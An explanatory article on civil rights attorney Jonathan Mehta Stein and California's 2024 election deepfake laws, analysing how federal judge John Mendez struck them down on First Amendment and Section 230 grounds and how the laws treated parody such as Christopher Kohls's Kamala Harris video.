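# Jonathan Mehta Stein on free speech, parody and regulating AI election content

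## Stein, the California laws and the free speech rules they had to meet

Jonathan Mehta Stein is an American civil rights attorney whose organisation sponsored two California laws of 2024 against election deepfakes. An election deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone has digitally made or altered so that it seems to record something a candidate or election official never said or did. The dispute over the laws is about whether a state can forbid deceptive AI election media without forbidding political speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Stein held that a narrowly drawn law could do this. Makers of political parody disagreed and sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge ruled against both laws, one on free speech grounds and the other because it conflicted with a federal statute on online platforms.

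Before turning to AI and elections, Stein worked on voting rights as a staff attorney at the ACLU of California, a civil liberties organisation. Common Cause, a national group that campaigns on elections and government accountability, hired him to run its California branch from 1 May 2020. In November 2023 the branch launched the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) to propose state policy on digital threats to elections. Tech Policy Press' contributor profile, *Jonathan Mehta Stein*, names him as CITED's founder. Darius Kemp had taken over as the branch's executive director by July 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *California Common Cause*, so Stein no longer held the post when the final rulings came.

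### The case for acting

Stein described the problem through two imagined cases in a November 2023 guest commentary for CalMatters, *Californians want lawmakers to safeguard elections from artificial intelligence*. In one, a robocall in Joe Biden's voice gives hundreds of thousands of voters false information about polling places on the eve of an election. In the other, a conspiracy theorist fakes a video of an elections official admitting that voting machines can be hacked, and publishes it on a site built to look like a local newspaper. Stein wrote that new tools made both easy and that the federal government was "poorly positioned" to respond.

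The first case nearly happened within about two months. In late January 2024, between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents received AI-generated calls in which a fake Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2355* (2024), a staff analysis of a related bill. It was unclear how many people stayed home because of the calls.

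Early in 2024 Stein argued more sharply, in San José Spotlight's *Silicon Valley lawmaker targets AI political misinformation*, that people who wanted to deceive voters now had "powerful, cheap, easy to access tools" and that there was "no governmental response". The second claim was overstated for California, which had passed a law on political deepfakes in 2019. But that law covered only fakes of candidates, so it would have given Stein's imagined elections official no remedy.

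Stein also cited public opinion. In November 2023, DiCamillo (2023) reported the results of a poll by the Institute of Governmental Studies (IGS) at UC Berkeley in *Broad-based, bipartisan support for state government action to counter threats*. The poll found that 84% of California voters were concerned about the dangers that disinformation, deepfakes and AI posed to the 2024 elections, and that 73%, which Stein rounded to "nearly 3 in 4", thought the state government had a responsibility to act. It surveyed 6,342 registered voters, according to Digital Watch's *California voters demand government action against social media disinformation*, and found concern across party lines.

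It is less clear what the poll supports. The 84% combines voters who were "very" concerned with those who were "somewhat" concerned, and the question, as printed in the Berkeley IGS Poll (2023) tables, asked about disinformation, deepfakes and AI together. A voter worried about ordinary lies on social media would have answered the same way as one worried about cloned voices. A voter can also want the state to act without wanting a particular restriction on speech. The figures gave legislators a good reason to take up the issue, but public support for a speech law does not make it constitutional.

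### AB 2839: lawsuits against people who distribute deepfakes

State Assembly member Gail Pellerin, formerly the chief elections official of Santa Cruz County, wrote AB 2839 with CITED. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) applied to any person, committee or other entity that knowingly distributed an advertisement or "election communication" containing materially deceptive content. Materially deceptive content meant audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or modified digitally and that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It did not have to be made with AI, and small edits such as a change of brightness did not count. An election communication could be almost any public message about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the counting of votes, so the law could cover an ordinary unpaid post on social media.

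The content also had to fall into one of four groups:

- a candidate shown doing or saying something that never happened, if this was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects;
- an elections official shown in the same way in connection with a California election, if this was reasonably likely to undermine confidence in the outcome falsely;
- an elected official shown in that way, if either kind of harm was reasonably likely;
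- a voting machine, ballot, polling place or other equipment shown in a materially false way, if this was reasonably likely to undermine confidence in the outcome falsely.

No group specifically covered misleading people about how to vote, even though the Legislature, in its findings, gave the example of a robocall in the Governor's voice telling millions of people that their voting site had moved. Under the text, that call would have been illegal only if it was also likely to hurt a candidate or shake confidence in the result.

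The prohibition ran for the 120 days before any election in California. It continued for 60 days afterwards for content about elections officials and equipment, because disputes over the count are most likely then. It applied only to distributors who acted with "malice", which the statute defined as knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. The statute did not require an intention to deceive, so people who make a fake video as a joke could meet this definition simply because they know it is fake.

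AB 2839 exempted satire and parody only if the work was labeled "This ____ has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with "image", "audio" or "video" in the blank. The label had to stay on screen for the whole of a video, in text that the average viewer could easily read and that was no smaller than the largest other text on screen. Candidates who faked their own image or voice had to use a similar label.

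The law let candidates, campaign committees, elections officials and any "recipient" sue, and a recipient included anyone who had merely seen or heard the item. They could ask a court for an injunction (an order to stop distribution), damages and attorney's fees, but they had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. People who made and shared the content could be liable, but online platforms were not liable for hosting it.

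AB 2839 was considerably broader than the 2019 law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the earlier law applied only in the 60 days before an election, and only where the distributor meant to injure a candidate's reputation or trick a voter. Only the candidate depicted could sue, and satire needed no label. There was good reason to go further, since the 2019 law did not protect elections officials, but AB 2839 also dropped several limits that had kept the older law narrow.

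### AB 2655: duties for large platforms

Assemblymember Marc Berman, who had written the 2019 law, also wrote AB 2655, which placed duties on companies rather than on individual posters. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2655* (2024) applied to websites and apps with at least a million California users in the preceding 12 months, including social networks, video sites, search engines and advertising networks.

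After a California resident reported an item, the platform had 36 hours to respond and, if the item met the statute's conditions, 72 hours from the report to remove it. Removal applied to fakes of candidates, elections officials and elected officials that threatened harms much like those in AB 2839. The platform also had to find and remove copies of any item it took down. For other deceptive election material, and for the same kinds of fakes posted outside the removal period, the platform only had to add a label reading "This ____ has been manipulated and is not authentic."

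The removal duty covered the 120 days before an election, plus 60 days afterwards for content about elections officials. The labelling duty began six months before the election and also continued for 60 days afterwards for content about elections officials, equipment or the vote count. Both duties applied only if the platform knew that an item met the conditions or recklessly disregarded that fact.

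Candidates, elected officials and elections officials could sue if a platform ignored their report or they disagreed with its decision. The Attorney General and local prosecutors could also sue. Under the act, they could all win only an injunction or similar order making the platform comply, not damages.

AB 2655 exempted satire whether or not it was labeled, although accounts of the law differ on this. Section 20519(c) excludes materially deceptive content that "constitutes satire or parody", with no further condition. Only AB 2839 required a label. The exemption was still awkward for platforms, which had to decide within 72 hours whether a reported clip was satire.

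### AB 2355: disclosure in campaign advertisements

On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a third bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024), which requires political committees to state in their advertisements when they have used AI to generate or substantially alter the content. It prohibits no content, and the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator, enforces it, so private citizens get no new right to sue. It was not a CITED bill, and it was not part of the court case. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Pollard (2025) lists only AB 2655 and AB 2839 as the laws challenged by Christopher Kohls, the first of the parodists to sue.

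### The free speech rules

The First Amendment protects most false statements. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that it protects even some deliberate falsehoods, and the exceptions, such as defamation and fraud, are old and narrow. A state that penalises false political speech must therefore fit its law into one of those exceptions or pass the tests that apply to protected speech.

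To decide which test applies, courts first ask whether the law is a **content-based restriction**, one that singles out speech because of its subject or message. A rule about fake videos of candidates is content-based, while a limit on loudspeaker volume is not. Courts presume that content-based laws are unconstitutional.

Such a law survives only if it passes **strict scrutiny**. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) required California to show that it had a compelling interest and had chosen the least restrictive means of serving it. The second requirement is called **narrow tailoring**, and a law fails it if a measure that restricts less speech would serve the same purpose. Stein's side and its critics mostly argued over narrow tailoring, since the judge accepted that California had a compelling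 interest in protecting its elections.

The challenge to AB 2839 was both as-applied and facial. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff asks the court to find a law invalid for their own speech, while a **facial challenge** is to the law itself. In free speech cases, a facial challenge can succeed even when some uses of the law would be legitimate, if the unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) took this standard from a Supreme Court decision of the same year.

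The First Amendment also protects the right to stay silent, so a law that orders people to say something can also violate it. Such an order is called **compelled speech**, and a mandatory label on a parody is an example. Lawyers disagree about how strict the test for labels should be. The Assembly committee's staff expected courts to apply a more lenient test to AI disclosures in political advertisements, while the judge applied strict scrutiny to AB 2839's parody label.

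**Section 230** of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a separate obstacle that applies whether or not the speech is true or valuable. This federal statute bars anyone from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. In April 2024, five months before Newsom signed AB 2655, the same committee staff noted that the California Supreme Court had read Section 230 in 2018 as protecting platforms from injunctions as well as damages. The staff were writing about AB 2355, but injunctions were the main remedy under AB 2655.

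### Chronology

- **17 September 2024.** Newsom signed all three bills. AB 2839 took effect at once as an urgency measure, and it was the only one of the three in force for that year's presidential election, as the law firm Skadden noted in *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024). Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", sued the same day.
- **2 October 2024.** Judge John A. Mendez issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a final decision, against AB 2839. The law had been in force for 15 days. He left only its disclosure rule for audio-only media standing.
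- **5 August 2025.** Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230 overrode AB 2655, and did not decide the free speech claims against it.
- **29 August 2025.** Mendez held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and permanently barred the state from enforcing it against the plaintiffs.

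## The argument that a narrow law does not violate the First Amendment

The fullest constitutional argument that carries Stein's name is a joint op-ed about AB 2655, which the Sacramento Bee ran in September 2024 while the bill awaited Newsom's signature. Berman (2024), in *A California bill would ban deepfakes that could swing the election*, shares the byline with Stein. Part of the text is in Berman's first person, so it is safest to treat the argument as belonging to both. It has five premises:

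- Protecting elections from disinformation designed to defraud voters is a compelling government interest.
- The duties fall only on the largest platforms, which profit from hosting political debate.
- Those platforms have to block only limited content that they know to be a materially deceptive election deepfake.
- They have to block it only in a "tight window" around an election, and outside that window a label is enough.
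- The extra work is reasonable, because platforms already have to review posts for child sexual abuse material.

Berman and Stein concluded that the bill was narrowly tailored and therefore "does not violate the First Amendment". With that wording, they accepted strict scrutiny, the hardest test, and claimed that the bill passes it. They cited no court decisions. Berman sounded less sure in April, when he told the Assembly's elections committee that he did not have a perfect solution and that the courts would probably have to deal with it, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Elections* (2024).

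Stein's other statements on the bills assert the conclusion without arguing for it. In Common Cause's *Three Bills Addressing Dangers of AI to Elections Pass Assembly Floor*, Stein called their passage a step forward "while still respecting the First Amendment and innovation". In a statement released by the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman (2024), Stein described AB 2655's requirements for platforms as "modest steps". Common Cause described AB 2839 as "respecting the First Amendment" in *Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Laws to Address Unregulated AI's Threat to Democracy*, but Stein's own quotation in that release does not mention free speech.

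CITED's staff made the more detailed case. Common Cause's *CITED*, a set of unsigned notes on the First Amendment, defends both laws point by point. CITED's policy director, Leora Gershenzon, testified for both at the April hearing. Stein did not testify there.

Mendez never decided whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment, because he resolved the challenge to it under Section 230. His two orders on AB 2839 come closest to testing the op-ed's argument, since both laws targeted materially deceptive content and similar harms.

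### The state's interest

Mendez accepted the first premise in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), finding that political deepfakes pose a risk to elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. He relied on Supreme Court precedent, the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire and the state's expert, who reported research that deepfakes can confuse voters, keep some from voting and weaken their trust in results.

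This finding is about risk, so it did not require proof that a deepfake had changed an election. The op-ed's examples would not have proved that. One is a fake video of President Zelenskyy ordering Ukrainian forces to surrender, which was not about an election, and another is a fake sex video of Cara Hunter, a Northern Ireland candidate who won anyway.

### Knowing falsehoods

Berman and Stein stressed that platforms would have to act only on content they knew to be deceptive. The statute was a little broader, since it also covered reckless disregard. It was still narrower than the April version of the bill, which applied if a platform "should know". Either way, the argument assumes that a state may suppress political speech because it is knowingly false. Mendez rejected that assumption, relying on two Supreme Court decisions.

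In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama city commissioner sued over errors in a civil rights advertisement. The Court ruled that public officials cannot win damages for false statements about their official conduct unless the speaker acted with "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. AB 2839 borrowed this standard. But the Court also said that American law does not allow suits for libel of the government itself. In his preliminary injunction order for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, Mendez read *Sullivan* as protecting even deliberate lies about the government, and he treated AB 2839 as a penalty for criticising the government.

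That reading fits some parts of AB 2839 better than others. A fake video of a rigged voting machine is arguably a lie about a public institution, but a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe is a lie about a person, who can still sue under *Sullivan* if the lie is defamatory and the speaker knew it was false.

*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) did more damage to the state's case. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and the Court struck down the federal law that made this a crime. The justices accepted that the government can punish some lying, such as lying to officials on official business or impersonating a government officer. Mendez held that these exceptions depend on harms the law already recognises, and that harm to "electoral integrity" is not one of them. He also noted that Justice Breyer, who voted to strike the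 law down, and Justice Alito, who voted to uphold it, both warned against letting the state judge truth in certain areas, and he thought this especially dangerous in politics.

In the *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), the California Attorney General replied that AB 2839 did not make the state an arbiter of truth, because it applied only to media showing people doing or saying things they indisputably had not done or said. Gershenzon had made the same point to legislators, telling them, "It either happened or it didn't happen." Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, similarly argues that a deepfake puts words in a candidate's mouth.

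This is a good answer to the worry that officials would rule on matters of opinion. Whether a recording is genuine is usually not open to argument, unlike whether a candidate "supports insurrection". But it does not overcome *Alvarez*, in which the Court protected the lie about the medal even though it was just as easy to check. The state needed to show a recognised harm as well as a clear falsehood.

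### Fraud, defamation and impersonation

California therefore tried to fit AB 2839 into the old exceptions. Its lawyers pointed out that the law's malice requirement matched the rule for defamation of public figures. For fraud, they relied on *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), in which a federal appeals court upheld parts of an Idaho law against lying to get farm records or farm jobs. Under that decision, the First Amendment does not protect lies tied to a legally recognised harm or told for material gain. The lawyers argued that the votes a candidate gains by tricking voters with a deepfake are a material gain.

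Mendez rejected both comparisons. Defamation law provides a remedy for harm to reputation, while AB 2839 applied to content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects". Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered an injury, and AB 2839 required neither. He added that intent to deceive and manipulate voters is not enough under *Alvarez*.

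The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, filed an amicus brief (a brief from a non-party) that compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness. Mendez answered by quoting EPIC's concession that "AB 2839 sweeps more broadly". Even so, impersonation seems the best of the three comparisons for part of the law. A cloned voice of a county registrar giving false instructions is close to an example the justices gave in *Alvarez*.

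In 2024 Mendez wrote that AB 2839 involved none of the harms recognised in *Alvarez*. In 2025 he accepted that some of the law's applications were constitutional, because it covered some defamatory or fraudulent speech, but he objected to everything else it covered.

### How much speech AB 2839 covered

CITED wrote in its notes that "only bad actors" had anything to worry about because AB 2839 prohibited only deepfakes that were "intended to deceive", but the statute contained no such requirement. The state's lawyers were more careful, listing eight conditions that all had to be met, including malice, digital alteration, a realistic appearance, one of the listed subjects, a likely harm and distribution close to an election.

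Mendez sometimes overstated the law's reach too. He wrote in 2024 that all deepfakes were "automatically subject to civil liability", ignoring most of those eight conditions. He also suggested that the law might cover AI-generated estimates of voter turnout, although an estimate does not obviously depict any of the people or equipment on the statute's list. His main objections do not depend on these claims.

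Defamation law limits plaintiffs to people who have suffered harm, but AB 2839 let any recipient of deceptive election content seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it. Mendez thought this would encourage malicious suits and frighten people out of lawful speech. Aaron Terr of FIRE, a free speech group, warned that even sharing a fake to criticise it could violate the law. The person sharing it would know it was fake, which would satisfy the malice requirement. A clear enough warning might stop any reasonable viewer from taking the clip as real, but the person would have to rely on a court to agree.

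Another drawback is that the law could prohibit a campaign from using a fake image to dramatise a true accusation. In the April hearing, Bill Essayli, a Republican Assembly member, asked about a realistic image of an opponent taking a bag of cash from a shady donor, when the opponent had really accepted a cheque. Gershenzon replied that Essayli would have to find another way to make the point, but could still make it in words.

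Mendez also found that AB 2839 discriminated between speakers and viewpoints. If they added a disclosure, candidates could distribute fakes of themselves and broadcasters could air deceptive content, but most other people could not. The law penalised fakes that harmed a candidate or undermined confidence in a result, but not those that helped a candidate or increased confidence.

California had argued that the court should uphold the law because its legitimate uses, such as stopping foreign deepfakes or fake calls telling people not to vote, outnumbered its bad ones. Mendez rejected this argument after finding that the law discriminated by viewpoint, holding that legitimate uses cannot justify upholding such a law. The finding is open to question on candidates, because the statute referred to harm to the prospects of "a candidate", not only the one depicted, and a fake that makes one candidate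 look heroic may well hurt the opponent. The point about confidence is harder to answer, because the law plainly did not cover a fake video falsely reassuring voters about a broken machine.

Much of this would also count against AB 2655. Its removal duty rested on similar predictions of harm, so Mendez's reasoning most weakens the op-ed's premise that the law covered only "limited content." The objection about who could sue does not apply, because AB 2655 gave ordinary recipients no right to sue and allowed no damages.

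### Less restrictive alternatives

On narrow tailoring, Mendez named several less restrictive laws that California could have written:

- a law limited to false speech that actually causes interference with voters, coercion or intimidation;
- a law limited to checkable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting;
- a law under which only candidates who had suffered actual harm could sue.

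He also listed measures that restrict no speech, including counterspeech (answering false speech with more speech), fact-checking, public education about AI and official committees to combat deceptive content. Laws on defamation, privacy and copyright already gave some victims a remedy.

A law about voting procedures would have suited Stein's argument, since it would have covered the robocall about polling places that Stein imagined. AB 2839 instead regulated speech about candidates, which carried constitutional risk, and only partly covered speech about voting procedures, its most defensible target.

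California's lawyers argued that counterspeech does not work on deepfakes. Their expert described deepfakes as "sticky", meaning they keep influencing people who know they are fake. They also spread faster than corrections, often in private groups and encrypted messages that officials cannot see. The plaintiffs' expert answered that X's user-written corrections, called Community Notes, and its chatbot, Grok, were already working at scale. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs, finding that California had not shown that the alternatives would fail or that it had explored them.

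Plaintiffs offered evidence that people are adopting these tools, but that does not show that the tools undo the effect of a convincing fake, so the state's expert had a point that the order does not really answer. But California had the burden of proof, and its own officials had been more optimistic. At a joint legislative hearing in June 2024, Michael Somers, who manages election security for the California Secretary of State, said experts believed that the office's existing methods could work whether or not the misinformation was made with AI. The main method was "prebunking", or giving voters accurate information before false information reaches them. A colleague said that these messages received 41 to 51 million impressions on each platform, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Elections and Constitutional Amendments*.

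The Secretary of State was later a defendant in the case, and the state's lawyers told the court that the government could not feasibly predict and prebunk every deepfake. Both statements can be true, because prebunking works well against lies about election dates and voting rules, which are easy to anticipate, but is much less useful against a surprise video of a candidate taking a bribe. Somers himself said that misinformation spreads faster than corrections and that AI would make this worse. Still, the testimony made it harder to argue that only a ban would help.

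CITED's adviser David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, addressed the free speech question at the same hearing. He said he was not a lawyer and pointed to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. He said the act does not change which speech is illegal. It is therefore a model for a different kind of law from AB 2655, which told platforms what content to remove.

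### Vagueness and underinclusiveness

Mendez did not rule on the vagueness claim in 2024, but in 2025 he held that AB 2839 was also too vague, because people could not tell in advance what it prohibited. He gave the example of a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please the candidate's supporters and offend other voters, so whether it "harms" the candidate depends on the viewer. When he asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris, the video at the centre of the case, the lawyer took no position.

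CITED had defended the law by arguing that courts apply a "reasonable person" standard all the time. They do, but the standard governs whether a clip looks real, while Mendez's complaint was about predicting the clip's effect on an election. Gershenzon had also conceded to Essayli that there were "gray areas", and could say only that an oversized, cartoonish bag of cash "probably" fell outside the bill.

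A law can also fail because it covers too little, which courts call **underinclusiveness** and which suggests that the state is not pursuing the interest it claims. California asked Mendez to keep the disclosure rules even if he struck down the rest of AB 2839. He refused because those rules applied to satire and to fakes that candidates made of themselves. On their own, they would have required labels on jokes while leaving more harmful, deliberately deceptive fakes unlabeled.

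### Platforms, time limits and the burden of compliance

The op-ed's remaining premises concern features of AB 2655 that Mendez's free speech rulings hardly address. AB 2839 applied to anyone, so he had no reason to consider whether limiting a law to the largest platforms makes it narrower. That limit reduces the number of companies with legal duties, but the posts those companies would have to remove belong to ordinary users, most of whom have their audience on the largest platforms.

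AB 2839 had a time limit much like AB 2655's, and Mendez gave it no weight in either order. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that opposed AB 2655, told the April hearing that with primaries included the bill would probably apply 60% to 75% of the time. Her estimate is plausible, since two elections at least 120 days apart would put 240 days, or about two-thirds of a year, inside the removal period, which is too long to call a "tight window".

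The op-ed's argument would have been stronger for a ban lasting days rather than 120 days. Mendez quoted Justice Brandeis's 1927 statement that the remedy for false speech is more speech, but Brandeis made this conditional on there being time for discussion to expose the falsehood. Berman and Stein's best reason for removal was that a deepfake might appear "on the eve of Election Day", when there is no such time. A candidate targeted four months earlier has plenty of time to respond.

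Requiring labels outside the window is less restrictive than requiring removal. In 2024 Mendez wrote that a narrow enough labelling rule might be constitutional, but by 2025 he was applying strict scrutiny to compelled labels too. This part of the op-ed's argument is therefore weaker than it looked when Berman and Stein made it.

The comparison with child sexual abuse material is the weakest premise. Federal law requires platforms to report such material when they learn of it, but does not require them to search for it. The material is also illegal in any context, while the legality of a political fake may depend on whether it is a joke, who is in it and what harm it is likely to do. Khara Boender of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, pointed out a technical difference at the April hearing. Platforms find known abuse images by comparing files against databases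 of digital fingerprints, called hashes, but a new deepfake is not in any database. Hashes could help a platform find copies of a fake it had already removed, as AB 2655 required, but could not help it decide whether to remove the fake in the first place.

Harris, who had testified for the bill before Boender spoke, said that the big platforms have ample resources and already remove abuse material and terrorist content effectively. Even if so, this shows only that they can afford to comply. Narrow tailoring depends on how much lawful speech a rule suppresses, and a platform can comply cheaply by removing too much. The free-market R Street Institute's *New California 'deep-fake' laws threaten political speech* predicts that a flood of user reports would push platforms to do so. Boender cited copyright law, under which platforms took down political advertisements after complaints, many of which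 turned out to be lawful advertisements. AB 2655 somewhat reduced the incentive to remove too much by ruling out damages. But candidates and officials could sue a platform for leaving a post up, while the act gave users no right to sue when a platform wrongly took one down.

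## Telling deception from satire and parody

Anyone who bans deceptive fakes needs a way to tell them from jokes. Stein came closest to describing one in a January 2024 interview with the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, a month before legislators introduced either bill.

### Stein's examples

When the host of the KQED interview *How AI Could Threaten Our Elections* asked for concrete cases, Stein began with a fake clip of Joe Biden falling on the stairs of Air Force One, meant to make him look silly. Stein called this "playful", immediately added "That's a bad word for it", and moved on to "much more dangerous stuff". These were the two cases from the CalMatters commentary: the robocall in Biden's voice about polling places, and the fake elections official "caught on tape" saying that voting machines can be hacked. Stein added that the official might also call mail ballots insecure.

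Stein stated no formal test, so any rule has to be read into the examples. Three differences stand out:

- The robocall contains a false fact about voting, and a voter who believes it may go to the wrong place.
- The fake official provides false evidence that an election is insecure, which Stein said conspiracy theorists could use to attack its legitimacy.
- The makers of the robocall and the fake official want people to believe them, while the maker of the Biden clip, as Stein described it, wants people to laugh at Biden.

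Intent to deceive seems to matter most, because it also explains examples that have nothing to do with voting procedures or fraud. Stein told KQED about fake audio from an election in Slovakia, in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote and raising taxes on beer. He called the beer tax "silly" but thought that both parts were meant to destabilise the election and influence voters. He also objected to an advertisement by Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign that used a fake photo of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci. In their September op-ed, Berman and Stein also cited fake pictures that flattered Trump by showing him with Black supporters. A trivial or even complimentary fake could therefore count as harmful if someone made it to mislead.

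A playful fake can still fool people. Biden had stumbled on the stairs of Air Force One in 2021, so a realistic fake of a fall could easily have passed for news footage. That may be why Stein withdrew the word so quickly.

The test under AB 2839 was whether a reasonable person would take the clip for a real recording and whether it was likely to cause one of the listed harms. The statute did not require that the maker wished to deceive, though that wish best explains Stein's examples.

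Stein does not appear to have replied directly to the charge that the laws censored satire. The op-ed mentions neither satire nor the Kamala Harris video that made satire the main issue, though it came out more than five weeks after the video. In a statement released by Assemblymember Marc Berman's office that August, Stein spoke of voters being "deceived and defrauded" but did not mention jokes.

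CITED answered the charge in unsigned notes that Common Cause published after Newsom signed the bills. According to the notes, AB 2839 did not touch things that were "obviously fake, jokey, cartoonish, or satirical", and only parodies realistic enough to fool a reasonable person needed a label. This is a fair summary of the bill's text, but it omits how large the label had to be. CITED also assumed that jokes and realistic fakes are mostly separate groups. Voice cloning makes them overlap, because even an absurd script can now be read in a convincing voice.

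### The Kamala Harris video

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a video titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" to X and YouTube. He had used AI to alter the audio of a Harris campaign advertisement, so that a copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said she had trained under "the ultimate deep state puppet". Kohls had roughly 80,000 followers on X. Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video the same day without saying it was a parody, and his post drew over 100 million views, according to the complaint that Mendez summarised in his 2024 order for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California.

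Kohls maintained that the video was obviously a parody, with or without a label, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. Fortune (2024) reported that Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at UC Berkeley, thought the voice was very good but that most people would not believe it was Harris's. Farid is probably right about most people, but if only 1% of the roughly 100 million views misled the viewer, that would still be about a million times.

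Two days after the video appeared, Governor Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in such an advertisement "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill "in a matter of weeks", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk faces off with Gavin Newsom*. Musk replied with a crude joke about parody being legal in America.

Critics trace the laws to this exchange. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that also sued, wrote in its complaint that after Newsom's post the legislature "heard the call" and passed two laws. Mendez likewise wrote in 2024 that the legislature had enacted AB 2839 in response to Kohls's videos and other deepfakes.

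Berman and Pellerin introduced AB 2655 on 14 February 2024, according to the California Legislature, and AB 2839 a day later. Kohls posted his video more than five months after that, so it could not have prompted them to introduce the bills. AB 2839's findings also include a robocall about voting sites and an elections official "caught on tape", much like Stein's examples from January.

But legislators changed AB 2839 considerably as it went through the legislature. In April, the bill exempted satire outright, according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024). Its definitions of advertisements and election communications listed television, radio, telephone, text messages and print, but not the internet. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024), an analysis for a 2 July hearing, described the bill the same way on both points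 and recorded that it was not an urgency measure.

The final act, as published by the California Legislature, required a label on satire, covered distribution through the internet and took effect immediately. Legislators made these changes through amendments dated 3 July, 15 August and 23 August, but it is unclear which made which. The first came before Kohls's video and the other two after it. CITED's bills were therefore not written to target the video, but legislators may have extended one of them to cover it.

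### The parody label

AB 2839 required satire to carry an eleven-word label at least as large as any other text on screen. If a parodist fills the screen with one word, as campaign advertisements often do, a label in the same size will not fit beside it. Kohls said the label would cover the entire frame of his video and make it almost unviewable, and Mendez agreed that it would take up the whole screen.

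The act also prohibited people from removing the label or knowingly reposting the material without it. The Harris video shows why legislators might want this. Kohls had put the word "parody" in his title, which was easy to lose when somebody else shared the clip, whereas a label inside the picture stays in the file.

Visible marks have weaknesses too. Stein had said in the KQED interview that people could edit out the watermarks added by AI tools or, more worryingly, add them to genuine footage to make it look fake. Stein preferred provenance data hidden in the file. A parody label could also be misused this way, since anyone could add one to a real recording of a candidate.

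In 2024 Mendez held that the label was compelled speech, reasoning that it forced parodists to deliver a message they would not otherwise deliver and so diluted their own. States have more freedom to require disclosures in commercial speech, such as product advertising, but Mendez did not regard a parody of a campaign advertisement as an advertisement. He added that the label would fail even a more lenient test, because text of that size "drowns out" the parodist's message.

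In his 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, Mendez concluded that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". California had compared the label to campaign finance disclosures, which courts review less strictly. Mendez rejected the comparison because satirists do creative work, and because compelled statements of fact outside commerce must still pass strict scrutiny. He also cited a 2019 appeals court decision against a San Francisco rule that would have made a warning fill 20% of an advertisement. AB 2839's label could fill far more.

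The objection to the label's size is convincing, but a legislature could easily change the size. The objection to requiring any label is more serious for Stein's side, because no redrafting can answer it. Part of the pleasure of parody is noticing the imitation, and a label can spoil that. The risk is greatest for deadpan humour and smaller for Kohls's video, which was called a parody in its title and still found an audience. A short line at the bottom of the screen would probably not have ruined it. Under the First Amendment, though, the choice to add one belongs to Kohls, and his voluntary label does not entitle the state to dictate the wording.

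### The critics' case and *Hustler v. Falwell*

Most of the critics objected to satirists having to explain themselves. FIRE compared the rule to making a comedian announce every joke before telling it. The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California attorney and blogger who sued alongside it, said they use humour to "communicate truth" and criticise powerful people, and that this is core political speech.

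The main precedent on satire of public figures is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler had printed a mock liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell seemed to recall a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The magazine labeled it a parody in small print at the bottom. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the piece as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award, holding that a public figure cannot recover damages for emotional distress caused by such a parody without showing that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

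Mendez quoted *Falwell*'s history of political cartoons, which goes back to one portraying George Washington as an ass. *Falwell* gives critics a strong argument against punishing a fake for being cruel or humiliating. A law cannot treat ridicule of a candidate as an injury in itself, and AB 2839 came close to doing so by covering realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation.

*Falwell* does not settle what happens when people believe the parody. The jury found that the Hustler piece was not believable, and the Court still allowed claims over false statements of fact. A realistic deepfake may look exactly like such a statement. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. That finding helped the plaintiffs show that AB 2839 covered their work, but it also gave California some reason to worry about the videos.

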